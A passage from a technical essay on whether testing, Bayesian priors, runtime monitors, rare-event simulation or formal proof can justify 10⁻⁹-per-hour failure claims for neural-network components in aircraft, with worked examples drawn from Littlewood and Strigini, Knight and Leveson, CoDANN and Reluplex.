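Testing is harder to dismiss for some learned components. A runway detector processes many images a second, but it is used for only one approach per flight, and the approach is the more sensible unit to count. A hundred computers could run ten billion simulated approaches in about four months if each took a tenth of a second. Computing time would then not be the obstacle, but the developers would need billions of different approaches, with conditions occurring as often as they do in service, and a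 reliable way to check each answer. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, make the same point about software generally. They say that cheap computing allows far more testing, but that assessors then have to trust the test equipment and the program that checks the answers.

Butler and Finelli also assume that the failure probability per input stays constant. This simplifies testing, because the tester would otherwise have to estimate the probability separately for each stage of a mission. Butler and Finelli reject having several separately written programs vote on each answer as a way to avoid lengthy testing, because showing that the programs fail independently would take just as long.

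In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) makes the more basic objection that, because software failures are systematic, measuring them as if they were random is infeasible and does little to uncover the design problems behind them. Butler and Finelli agree that a program is either right or wrong on each input but, like Pai, derive its failure probability from the inputs it receives. Khlaaf is right that this probability would not tell developers what to fix.

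### What a perfect record is worth

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an assessor should believe about a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. They assumed that failures occur at a constant rate, that the test resembled service, and that the assessor had no opinion about the rate beforehand. The probability that the program survives another *t* hours is then

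$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failure. An assessor would need to have already seen a billion failure-free hours to give it an even chance of completing a billion more.

They did not think the 10⁻⁹ requirement was absurd. They estimated that it allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, which seems reasonable when each aircraft has many critical systems. But the fleet's service record could not confirm that the requirement was met either. At 3,000 hours a year each, the aircraft would fly 90 million hours in total. Even with no catastrophic failure in that time, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate would be about 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 33 times the requirement.

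IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing for validating the most critical software. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, another part of the standard acknowledges that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Some people have cited Littlewood and Strigini to defend aviation's software standard, which sets no failure probability, but the two did not intend their work to support that position. In 2011 they wrote that if an analysis shows only limited confidence in a flight control system, the people deciding whether to use it ought to know. They also denied having set a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴, on what anyone can demonstrate. In their view, the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence its developers have the resources to collect.

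### What prior evidence can add

Assessors rarely start with no opinion. They may know how the developers worked, how similar systems performed, or what other analyses found. Bayesian statistics lets them combine this knowledge with the test. They express it as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. With the family of priors that Littlewood and Strigini used, the probability of surviving another *t* hours becomes

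$$\left(\frac{b + t_0}{b + t_0 + t}\right)^a,$$

where *a* and *b* describe the prior. If *a* is 1, *b* works like a number of failure-free hours that the assessor credits before the test begins, and the test can be shorter by that amount. The saving has to be justified, though. An assessor who wants even odds of surviving a million hours, and can test for only 1,000, has to credit the other 999,000 in advance. In this case the test contributes almost nothing.

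Choosing *a* and *b* also commits the assessor to a probability for every possible failure rate, which is usually more than anyone can defend. Bishop, Povyakalo, Strigini, Zhao and others developed an alternative called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for example "I am 90% sure that the rate is below this value". Many priors fit such a statement. The assessor updates all of them and keeps the worst result, as *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes.

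Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a component contains no fault that could cause a catastrophe, and can say nothing about its failure rate if it does. The assessor wants to be 95% sure that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁹ per hour. The worst case puts the remaining 10% just above 10⁻⁹, where the fault is hardest to detect but still breaks the requirement. After *t* hours without failure, the odds in favour of the component are

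$$\frac{0.9}{0.1} \times e^{10^{-9}t}.$$

They have to rise from 9 to 19, which takes about 750 million hours. The prior has reduced the test to a quarter of the 3 billion hours in the table, but a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still need 250 years. (If the assessor were only 50% sure at the start, the test would take 2.9 billion hours and the prior would save almost nothing.)

### Building up confidence in service

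The same prior is more useful for a smaller claim. The assessor can ask how likely the component is to operate without failure for the next few months, rather than bound the failure rate for the whole life of the aircraft type.

Suppose it has already run for *t* hours without failing. If it has a dangerous fault, let *x* be the probability that the fault would have stayed hidden for that long. The probability that the component fails in the next *t* hours is

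$$\frac{0.1\,x(1-x)}{0.9 + 0.1\,x}.$$

The assessor doesn't know *x*, so they use the value that gives the highest chance of failure, which is about 0.49. A component with a much higher failure rate would probably have failed already, and one with a much lower rate would probably survive the next period too. The highest chance of failure is 2.6%, compared with 50% for the assessor who started with no opinion. The 2.6% figure depends only on the prior and on how long the next period is relative to the clean record.

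| Length of the next period, relative to the clean record | Highest probability of failure |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.4% |
| Equal | 2.6% |
| Ten times | 7.3% |

*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses this kind of reasoning to explain how authorities could justify certifying an aircraft after perhaps 1,000 test flights, when the type may go on to make 100 million or more. At first they need confidence only for the first six months and the few aircraft delivered by then. If those months pass without failure, the longer record supports the next six months with a larger fleet. The paper calls this bootstrapping. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, report that Bishop and colleagues have since formalized the approach for self-driving vehicles that enter service in stages.

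With the 90% prior, the authority would face a risk of up to 2.6% in each stage that doubles the total number of flights. The risk over the whole life of the type cannot exceed 10%, because the component can only fail if it has a fault. These limits are useful but much too high for a catastrophic failure. If the first stage is 1,000 two-hour flights, the safety objective allows a probability of only 2 × 10⁻⁶, about 13,000 times less than 2.6%.

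In the formula, the product *x*(1 − *x*) is never more than a quarter, so for a strong prior the worst risk is about a quarter of the assessor's initial doubt. To reduce this risk to 2 × 10⁻⁶, the assessor would have to be 99.9992% sure before service began that the component had no dangerous fault. The objective becomes easier to meet as the fleet grows, because it allows more failures over more hours, so the claim is weakest when the first passengers fly.

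Bootstrapping also depends on noticing failures, and a misleading output that happened to do no harm may leave no trace. Salako and Muhammad consider a monitor that can make a self-driving car brake. If the car brakes and nothing happens, the developers have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise to tell whether braking was necessary. Salako and Muhammad also show that a log that records failures but not their type, such as false alarm or missed danger, can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when analysts try to use it conservatively.

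### Where the prior must come from

An assessor can't justify 99.9992% from the reputation of a development method. If a method has succeeded on all *n* previous systems, and the assessor had no earlier opinion of it, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that it succeeds again at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 20 successes, there is still a 1 in 22 chance that the method will fail on the next system. The estimate also applies only if the new system resembles the old ones, and the first learned components will have few predecessors.

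Littlewood and Strigini (2011) note that good development practice mainly supports a claim that the software has no faults, rather than a claim about a particular failure rate. Good development practice is therefore a natural source for the 90% in the example above. A conventional program might have no dangerous faults. The developers of a neural network, however, expect it to give some wrong answers, so they can't make the same claim about the network itself. They would have to argue that none of its wrong answers could lead to a catastrophe, which depends mostly on the rest of the aircraft.

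Dong and colleagues see their reliability method as a source of priors for learned systems, but its bounds so far are only around one error in 200 inputs. Confidence in the analysis may also be misplaced. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, Strigini (2025) observes that expensive analyses showing accidents to be as improbable as required are often wrong. An assessor who claims to be 99.9992% sure is claiming that fewer than one in 100,000 such judgements would be wrong.

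### When conditions differ from the test

All the calculations so far assume that inputs in service are drawn from the same distribution as the test inputs. Even when they are, a test can contain no examples of a rare situation.

Suppose that a particular combination of low sun, wet tarmac and fresh markings occurs once in a million flight hours and always defeats the model. The failure rate can't be lower than 10⁻⁶ per hour, however well the model does otherwise. The developers test for 100,000 hours, which is more than 11 years of continuous flight. The probability that the situation never arises is

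$$e^{-10^5 \times 10^{-6}} = e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90.$$

Nine times out of ten, the developers would see no failures in the test from a component that is at least a thousand times worse than the catastrophic objective. The zero-failure rule would still be sound, because it would let them claim only 3 × 10⁻⁵ from that test, and the true rate could well be below that. They would be wrong to treat the absence of failures as evidence for any lower figure.

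The same floor could also come from a thousand situations that each arise once in a billion hours. Finding and correcting one would then reduce the failure rate by only a thousandth. Conventional software can behave this way. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of operation.

If conditions change after the test, the developers can sometimes adjust the bound. When no kind of input becomes more than *c* times as common as it was in the test, the failure probability can't rise by more than a factor of *c*. The earlier sign detector failed on 4.6% of signs when 5% of them came at night. For the operator who saw 20% of signs at night, no kind of input became more than four times as common, so the failure probability could be at most 18.4%, and it was actually 10%. The factor of four holds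 only if the signs seen at night are otherwise the same as before. If the system meets an input in service that the test could never have included, *c* is infinite and the old bound can't be adjusted to cover the new conditions.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, use conservative Bayesian inference to carry some evidence over. In their example, a self-driving car has a failure-free record from autumn and winter, and an assessor wants to know how far that record supports the claim that the car fails in at most one scenario in 1,000 in spring and summer. For each season, the assessor is 80% sure that the car fails in at most one scenario in 10,000. The assessor is also 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter, because the share of adverse scenarios falls from 14% to 9%, although no formula connects those shares to the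 90%.

With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, they report a confidence of 84.4% without a winter record and about 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. Both figures seem too high for a worst case. The stated assumptions guarantee only 82.7% without the winter record. When the winter record is included, the following beliefs satisfy every assumption and give 84.7%.

| Probability | Failure rate in winter, per scenario | Failure rate in summer, per scenario |
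|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% | 1 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% | Just above 10⁻³ | The same as in winter |
| 10% | 0 | Just above 10⁻³ |

The winter record therefore adds about two percentage points, not five and a half. A longer record could even lower confidence. After 10,000 failure-free winter scenarios, confidence under these beliefs is only 75.5%, because a perfect record that long fits the last row, a car that is perfect in winter and poor in summer, better than the first. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) found a similar effect within a single test. If the assessor can't rule out that one result influences the next, a long run of successes can eventually lower conservative confidence. An assessor who wants to reuse old evidence therefore needs good reasons to think that the old and new failure rates are linked.

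### A certificate for 10⁻⁹?

Most recent methods for learned systems deal with failure rates between about 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻², often in synthetic examples. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a much more ambitious approach, in which a regulator first sets an acceptable failure probability and developers then obtain a statistical certificate that their model meets it. The paper illustrates this with a car's emergency braking system and a limit of 10⁻⁹ per operating hour.

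| Source | Failure rate | What it refers to | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 4.9 × 10⁻³, upper bound | A random input | Synthetic two-dimensional points |
| Durand and colleagues | 5.8 × 10⁻³, estimate | A position on an approach | Simulation |
| Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues | 10⁻³, claimed with less than 90% confidence | A driving scenario | Hypothetical clean record and a prior |
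| Salako and Muhammad | 8 × 10⁻⁵, measured | A decision by a safety monitor | Illustrative log with 4 errors in 50,000 decisions |
| Levy and Perl | 10⁻⁹, target only | An operating hour | No measured rate |

The certificate relies on two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA takes an image the model classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, for example with added glare or noise. For each copy, it records the model's highest confidence in any wrong answer. If these scores follow a Normal distribution, or can be transformed to follow one, RoMA uses the tail of the fitted curve to estimate how often the model would choose a wrong answer. gRoMA averages these estimates over many images and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality.

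That margin alone rules out 10⁻⁹ in practice. Levy and Perl don't give the sample size needed for 99% confidence, but they note that developers can calculate it in advance. For a margin of 10⁻⁹, the formula gives about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ images, each with its own set of altered copies.

Fitting a curve removes the need to observe failures, but only by assuming the shape of the tail. On a Normal curve, a probability of 10⁻⁹ lies six standard deviations from the average, where a sample of a few thousand copies has no data. Suppose one copy in a million triggers a completely different response and always produces a wrong answer. A sample of 1,000 copies would miss it 99.9% of the time. The sampled scores could then pass the normality test, and the tool could report 10⁻⁹ when the true rate was 10⁻⁶. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling may miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, and that the guarantee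 fails if the scores are not Normal.

The procedure also starts only from images that the model classifies correctly. If the model misses 1% of pedestrians in unaltered images, the calculation leaves those misses out. The units differ too, since the tools estimate a probability per altered image while the limit is per hour. A camera taking ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If a single miss were enough to cause the failure, the limit per image would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴.

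Levy and Perl cite a comparison in which RoMA's estimates came within 1% of exact results on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks of about 300 neurons. That accuracy is good for comparing models that fail fairly often. But an error of up to one percentage point is ten million times 10⁻⁹, so the comparison provides no evidence that RoMA can estimate failure probabilities that small.

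## Can design, simulation or mathematical proof justify what testing cannot?

Authorities certify conventional aircraft against an objective of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic failures, without testing them for billions of hours. Engineers calculate the figure from failure rates they can measure, and rely on the design to justify multiplying those rates. Developers of a learned component could try something similar by adding a monitor, concentrating simulation on rare failures, or proving that some failures can't happen.

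### How conventional aircraft reach 10⁻⁹

Suppose a flight-control computer fails on average once in 100,000 hours. A fleet that has run such computers for a million hours will have had about ten failures, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. If an aircraft has two of these computers and can fly on either, the probability that both fail in the same one-hour flight is 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰. This calculation doesn't require anyone to observe a double failure, but it is valid only if the two computers fail independently.

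If 1% of the breakdowns come from a cause that disables both computers, such as fluid leaking into the bay they share, the probability of losing both rises to 10⁻⁷. A third computer in the same bay wouldn't reduce it.

Besides common mode analysis, the FAA describes two other ways to look for such causes. In zonal safety analysis, engineers check each part of the aircraft for equipment that could damage other equipment near it. In particular risk analysis, they trace the effects of outside events such as a bird strike, a burst tyre or lightning. The results are mostly judgements about the design, such as whether two cables are far enough apart. The agency also expects designers to combine several protections, including redundancy, separation, safety margins and failure warnings, because one alone is seldom enough.

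The 10⁻¹⁰ leaves out software errors, which developers address through the work required at level A.

The figure of 10⁻⁹ is therefore a weaker claim than it seems. The FAA says engineers should use its probability values only for "statistically controllable" contributors to a hazard, and that the values are not accident-rate goals or expectations. The agency has kept them since Concorde because aircraft designed to be fail-safe and assessed with both kinds of analysis have been acceptably safe in service. That record supports the whole practice rather than the number calculated for any one failure condition. Developers of a learned component can't rely on the record unless they can replace the parts of the practice that don't apply to their component.

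Complexity alone doesn't rule out such a justification. The FAA gives the example of a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind. Its software may be complex, but its possible failures are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the prediction. A neural network may also have only a few failure modes, but it is difficult to limit how often they occur.

### A monitor that catches the errors

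Take a learned function that gives a dangerous output once in 10,000 hours. A separate monitor checks each output and switches to a safe fallback if it finds an error, but misses one error in 100,000. If the misses are independent of the kind of error, dangerous outputs get through at a rate of

$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-9} \text{ per hour}.$$

Now suppose that 1% of the errors happen when low sun blinds the camera, and that the monitor uses the same camera. The monitor misses all of those errors, so the rate is at least 10⁻⁴ × 0.01, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. That is a thousand times the calculated rate, and improving the monitor on the other 99% of errors would barely reduce it. For the shared cause to add no more than another 10⁻⁹ per hour, it could account for at most one error in 100,000.

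Testing could support the 10⁻⁵ in principle, but it would take as long as testing the whole system directly. By the zero-failure rule, the monitor would have to catch about 300,000 independent errors in a row for 95% confidence. The learned function makes only one error in 10,000 hours, so collecting that many would take 3 billion hours. Developers could create errors artificially, by altering images or feeding the monitor wrong outputs, but this would show only how well the monitor catches the errors they thought of creating. Those may not include the ones it would miss.

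In 1986 Knight and Leveson published the best-known experiment on whether separately developed programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification, for deciding whether to launch a missile interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million inputs. On average, the programs failed on about 0.07% of inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%. Two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, compared with about 126 expected if each program had failed independently at its own rate.

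Eckhardt and Lee had already given a likely explanation in 1985, which is that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the probability that a newly developed program fails on input *x*. Even if two teams never speak to each other, the probability that both of their programs fail on a random input is

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta(x)^2] = p^2 + \text{Var}(\theta),$$

where *p* is the average failure probability. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose each program fails on one input in 10,000 on average, but all the failures fall on the hardest 1% of inputs, where each fails once in a hundred. Both then fail together on one input in a million, rather than the one in 100 million that independence would give.

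A monitor may do a different job from the function it watches, so different inputs may cause it to fail. For example, glare should not cause a failure in a monitor that checks a camera-based position against satellite navigation. The experiment therefore doesn't show that every monitor shares 1% of its failures with the function, but it does mean that developers can't assume the two fail independently just because separate teams built them. Butler and Finelli's objection that demonstrating independence takes as long as testing the system still applies.

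### A monitor that might be perfect

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) show how to multiply a probability for each of two channels without assuming that the channels fail independently. Channel A is complex, and developers expect it to contain faults. Channel B is so simple and so thoroughly analysed that it may have none. Either channel can bring the system to a safe state. For B, the assessor estimates the probability that it can ever fail, rather than how often it fails.

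The system fails only if both channels fail on the same demand, meaning an occasion when it has to act. B can fail only if it is imperfect. Therefore

$$\Pr(\text{A and B fail}) \leq \Pr(\text{A fails}) \times \Pr(\text{B is imperfect}).$$

The multiplication is valid because B was either perfect or imperfect from the day its developers finished it. Fog can make A more likely to fail and can expose a fault in B, but it can't create one. The bound also allows for the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

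If A fails on one demand in 10,000 and the assessor is 99.9% sure that B is perfect, the bound is 10⁻⁷ per demand. Reaching 10⁻⁹ would take 99.999% confidence that B is perfect, which is very high but easier to imagine for a page of simple logic than for a neural network.

The two probabilities are themselves uncertain, and doubts about them can be linked. Both development teams may have worked from the same mistaken requirement, for example. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by asking the assessor for a third number, *C*, the probability of a shared problem so serious that neither channel can be trusted at all. The bound becomes roughly

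$$C + p_A\,p_B,$$

where *p*<sub>A</sub> is the probability that A fails and *p*<sub>B</sub> the probability that B is imperfect. If *C* is one in a million, the total can't be lower than that, however good the channels are. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, also relax the demand for perfection. They let B be "quasi-perfect", with a failure probability so small that the fleet would probably never experience a failure.

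The rare-event claim in this approach depends on B being simple and its requirements being complete. Testing can't establish that B is perfect, though a single failure would show that it isn't. Developers can prove that a simple program meets its specification, or sometimes check every case, but they can't prove that the specification covers every hazard. If it omits one, the monitor can work exactly as specified and still let an error through.

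The argument also applies only to monitors that might be perfect. The conventional range checks on Dalla Corte's runway adviser plausibly qualify. A second neural network that flags unfamiliar images does not, because its developers expect it to be wrong on some inputs. Its probability of being imperfect is therefore 1, which makes the bound no better than channel A's failure rate.

### The traffic detection study

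*Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) analyses a real design, Daedalean's camera system for detecting nearby aircraft. The study was a joint project with EASA that ran from 2020 to 2021. A neural network finds aircraft in individual images, and a conventional tracking algorithm joins the detections into paths. The FHA covers two uses of the system, advising a pilot and serving an autonomous aircraft. The following table combines the main rows of the FHA.

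| Failure of traffic detection | Advising a pilot | Autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Lost and reported, no other aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Minor |
| Lost and reported, another aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Hazardous |
| Lost and not reported, no other aircraft on a collision course | Major | Hazardous |
| Lost and not reported, another aircraft on a collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
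| Misleading, but noticed by the crew or another system | Minor | Hazardous |
| Misleading and unnoticed | Major or hazardous, depending on traffic | Catastrophic |

Removing the pilot generally raises the severity class. The classes for the advisory use also assume that pilots stay as alert to traffic as they would without the system.

Reporting the failure lowers the severity class in several rows, but a monitor can report only what it can detect. A simple self-check may be enough to detect that a camera or computer has stopped working. It would not detect that the network has overlooked an aircraft in a clear image, because every part is still working. The monitor would have to find the aircraft itself, a task given to the network because it is hard to program.

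Cima and colleagues propose monitoring whether inputs resemble the training data. Some checks are simple, such as measuring an image's average brightness and contrast, or recording the altitude and time of day at which it was taken. Developers can calculate brightness and contrast separately for different parts of the image, since a picture can be acceptable overall but too dark where the aircraft appears. These checks may not be enough for images, so developers may also need a discriminator, which they can build with an autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image is unlike the training data.

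Every such check reduces the image to fewer numbers. If those numbers have the wrong distribution, so do the images, but unfamiliar images can still produce familiar values. Cima and colleagues therefore want developers to quantify how often unfamiliar inputs get past the monitor. They say the same kind of statistical analysis applies to the monitor as to the network. The monitor also doesn't help with errors on familiar images. In one of their pictures, a helicopter occupies one of 12 million pixels, and no monitor can recover detail that the camera didn't record.

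Tracking can remove isolated errors. If a one-pixel change is enough to correct the network, the next image will probably give the right answer. But errors in conditions with little training data come in runs. Cima and colleagues point out that such runs violate the assumption of uncorrelated errors that standard tracking filters require. A filter may also give more weight to detections the network reports with high confidence. For this to work, about 30% of the outputs with 70% confidence should be wrong. Modern networks often don't meet this condition, so developers have to check it and may have to rescale the confidence values.

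Some designers hope to avoid these problems by putting a trusted safety monitor around an untrusted function. When the monitor detects danger, it switches control to a simple recovery function. ASTM's standard F3269-17 describes this arrangement for unmanned aircraft, but EASA did not recognise the standard as an acceptable means of compliance. Cima and colleagues discuss a taxiing aircraft that stops if satellite and inertial navigation place it too far from the centreline, if a conventional vision program disagrees with the network, or if the image looks unfamiliar. They accept that this can work, but stopping is less safe on a runway that another aircraft needs, and an aircraft in flight can't stop.

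Switching can also introduce new faults. Even a perfect monitor would only detect failures, however frequent, and wouldn't make the function perform its task. Cima and colleagues conclude that the network, tracking and input monitor together need a relatively high assurance level, which designers shouldn't lower by adding an ASTM-style monitor. They leave open whether future work could justify giving such a monitor some credit. The published version omits, for confidentiality, the fault tree and DAL assignments, so outsiders can't check how the design would meet the rows classified as catastrophic.

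### Simulating rare failures

Ordinary simulation has the same problem as ordinary testing, because most runs are uneventful. Importance sampling concentrates the runs on conditions where failures are likely, then corrects for how rarely those conditions occur. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of situation *x* in service and *Q*(*x*) its probability in the simulation. Pai's formula for the failure probability, in which **1**<sub>*f*</sub>(*x*) marks the failures, becomes

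$$p = \sum_x \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,P(x) = \sum_x \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,Q(x).$$

Analysts draw situations from *Q* and give each failure a weight of *P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*).

Suppose low sun on a wet runway occurs on one approach in a million, and a runway detector fails on one in 1,000 of those approaches. If it never fails otherwise, its failure probability is 10⁻⁹ per approach. An estimate accurate to about 10% needs around 100 failures, which would take 100 billion simulated approaches if conditions occurred at their natural frequency. If the analysts simulate only wet runways in low sun, 100,000 runs are enough. Weighting each failure by 10⁻⁶, the probability of those conditions, again gives an estimate of 10⁻⁹.

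The saving depends on knowing which situations cause failures. If the detector also fails on one in ten approaches through wildfire smoke, and one approach in 10 million involves such smoke, the true failure probability is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. Analysts who never simulate smoke will still report 10⁻⁹, with a narrow confidence interval. The estimate is valid only if *Q* gives some probability to every situation in which the system can fail.

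Adaptive stress testing helps to find those situations. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues developed it on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of possible mid-air collisions. A search algorithm chooses disturbances step by step, such as sensor noise and manoeuvres by the other aircraft. Its reward rises when the two aircraft come dangerously close and falls with each unlikely disturbance. Over many attempts, it learns to find relatively probable failures. Engineers can study the resulting scenarios and use them to guide importance sampling. The search doesn't estimate the total probability of failure, and an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that there are no failures.

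Reported speedups vary widely, and the clearest figures come from self-driving cars. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) reports evaluating a highway driving system 2 to 20 times faster than with ordinary simulation. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports that training surrounding vehicles to create dangerous situations made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. If the upper figure applied to aviation, it would reduce 3 billion test hours to 30,000.

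These methods save computation but don't correct errors in the simulator. One source of error is the assumed frequency of each situation. The FAA publishes probabilities that applicants may use without further justification, but some entries list two values from different sources. For flight conditions that require a stall warning, one value is 10⁻² per flight and the other is 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is 2,500 times lower. Some conditions, including air colder than −70 °C, have no accepted standard value. An importance-sampling estimate is proportional to these frequencies, so a 2,500-fold error in the frequency produces a 2,500-fold error in the estimate.

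The simulated images may also be wrong. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023), in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, contrast cameras with radar. Engineers can model each step of radar detection from physics because the radar sends out a signal with known properties. Lighting, weather and backgrounds affect camera images in ways that are impractical to model in full. Simulation may therefore be more convincing for a learned function that processes radar data than for one that processes images.

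Simulator error limits the claim in a simple way. If *d* is the largest amount by which the simulator misstates the probability of any event, then

$$p_{\text{real}} \leq p_{\text{sim}} + d.$$

A simulated failure probability of 10⁻⁹ supports a similar claim about the real system only if *d* is also around 10⁻⁹. Suppose one real approach in a million contains a reflection that the simulator can't produce. The real failure probability could then be as high as 10⁻⁶, and running more simulations wouldn't reveal the problem.

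The rare-event claim therefore depends on the simulator including every dangerous situation at about the right frequency. Developers can test this against real data, but the amount of data limits what they can show. If they compare the simulator with 100,000 independent real approaches and find nothing it couldn't reproduce, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 approaches contain something the simulator lacks. Showing that fewer than one in a billion do would take about 3 billion real approaches. A physical argument might extend the claim beyond the data for a sensor that engineers understand as well as they understand radar.

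Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) suggest writing doubts of this kind into the safety argument as "defeaters", specific reasons a claim might not hold. The reflection would be one, and developers would have to answer it however many runs they had completed.

### Proving that a failure cannot happen

A formal proof covers every input in a stated range, including inputs that nobody has tested. Take a tiny network with one input *x* and output

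$$y = \max(0, x) - \max(0, x - 1).$$

Developers want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1 when *x* is between 0 and 10. If *x* is at most 1, the second term is zero, so *y* equals *x* and is also at most 1. If *x* is greater than 1, *y* is *x* − (*x* − 1), which is exactly 1. These two cases cover infinitely many inputs without relying on probability.

Larger networks contain many such terms, and each can be zero or positive. A network with 300 of them has up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, too many to check one by one. Reluplex, a program that Katz, Barrett and colleagues published in 2017, analyses many cases together and splits them only when necessary.

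They applied it to experimental networks for ACAS Xu, the version of the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The 45 networks, each with 300 neurons, replace a very large table of advice. Each network takes five numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible instructions, such as "strong left" or "clear of conflict", and the one with the lowest score is chosen. The results for three of the properties were as follows.

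| Situation | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The other aircraft is at least about 56,000 feet away and much slower | The score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | Proved for 41 networks; time ran out for 4 |
| The same | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring instruction | Proved for 1 network; counterexamples in 35 |
| The other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching | The network does not advise "clear of conflict" | Proved for 42 networks |

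The counterexamples are useful because each is a specific input for which the property fails. The proofs are stronger than any test result, but they apply only to the stated property and range of inputs. A network that never wrongly advises "clear of conflict" could still advise a turn in the wrong direction. Proving that two aircraft never collide would also require a model of how both respond to the advice. And the proof has to apply to the network as it runs on the aircraft, where rounding can change a result that is very close to a limit.

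Another property is robustness, which means that small changes to an input don't change the output. Gariel and colleagues distinguish local robustness, around one chosen input, from global robustness, around every possible input. Katz and colleagues concentrated on proving local robustness for ACAS Xu. Certification would need global robustness, which was still an open research problem in 2023.

Local proofs are still subject to the sampling problem. If developers prove that the network is robust around each of 10,000 independent test images, they can use the zero-failure rule to conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 3 in 10,000 images in service lack this property. The test for each image is much stricter, but the number of images still limits the bound. Developers also have to check that each original answer is right, because the network could give the same wrong answer everywhere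 around an image.

Gariel and colleagues identify two obstacles to using formal verification for computer vision. The first is that the methods did not scale well to the largest networks. Scaling has since improved somewhat. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual competition from 2021 to 2024, can handle image networks with millions of parameters, but typically only for small changes to individual images. The second obstacle is that nobody can formally define many of the properties that matter. For example, defining "the network detects aircraft in all weather" would require a mathematical description of every image that contains an aircraft. Gariel and colleagues mention one team that fully verified a vision network, but only with a complete model of the world and of how the camera forms an image. That proof applies only to the images the model describes, so it has the same weakness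 as a simulation.

Formal verification can support a rare-event claim only if the proved properties are sufficient for safety and the inputs stay within the range the proof covers. ACAS Xu takes five numbers as input, so a simple program can check the range in flight. Engineers can test whether the properties are sufficient by searching for simulated collisions that violate none of them. Such a collision would show that a property is missing, but finding none wouldn't show that the list is complete. For a camera-based detector, no one has yet stated precisely what property to prove.

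### Putting less trust in the learned part

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue for designs that depend as little as possible on learned components. On the view they describe, developers need near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which is infeasible for AI. They would therefore surround the learned part with simpler systems, some of them conventionally engineered and highly assured. In the 2025 edition, they ask for a "thorough" understanding of the internal design of critical components and their interactions. In an October 2025 position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, they argue that attention is shifting in the wrong direction, from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI".

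The main obstacle is perception. A simple program can check whether a planned turn would bring two aircraft too close, if it knows where both are. In many systems a learned component supplies those positions, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, say that on the dependability view its accuracy can't be assured. A program that relies on the same component will approve a turn into an aircraft that the component failed to detect.

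Adding different sensors is a partial solution. Cima and colleagues mention combining the camera network with sensors that have different types of errors, such as radar or receivers for the position signals that many aircraft broadcast. Those receivers don't help with aircraft that don't broadcast their position, but radar might.

Suppose that an aircraft without a transmitter comes onto a collision course once in 10,000 flight hours, and that the camera and the radar each overlook one such aircraft in 1,000. If their misses are independent, the autonomous aircraft fails to detect a threat at a rate of

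$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-10} \text{ per flight hour}.$$

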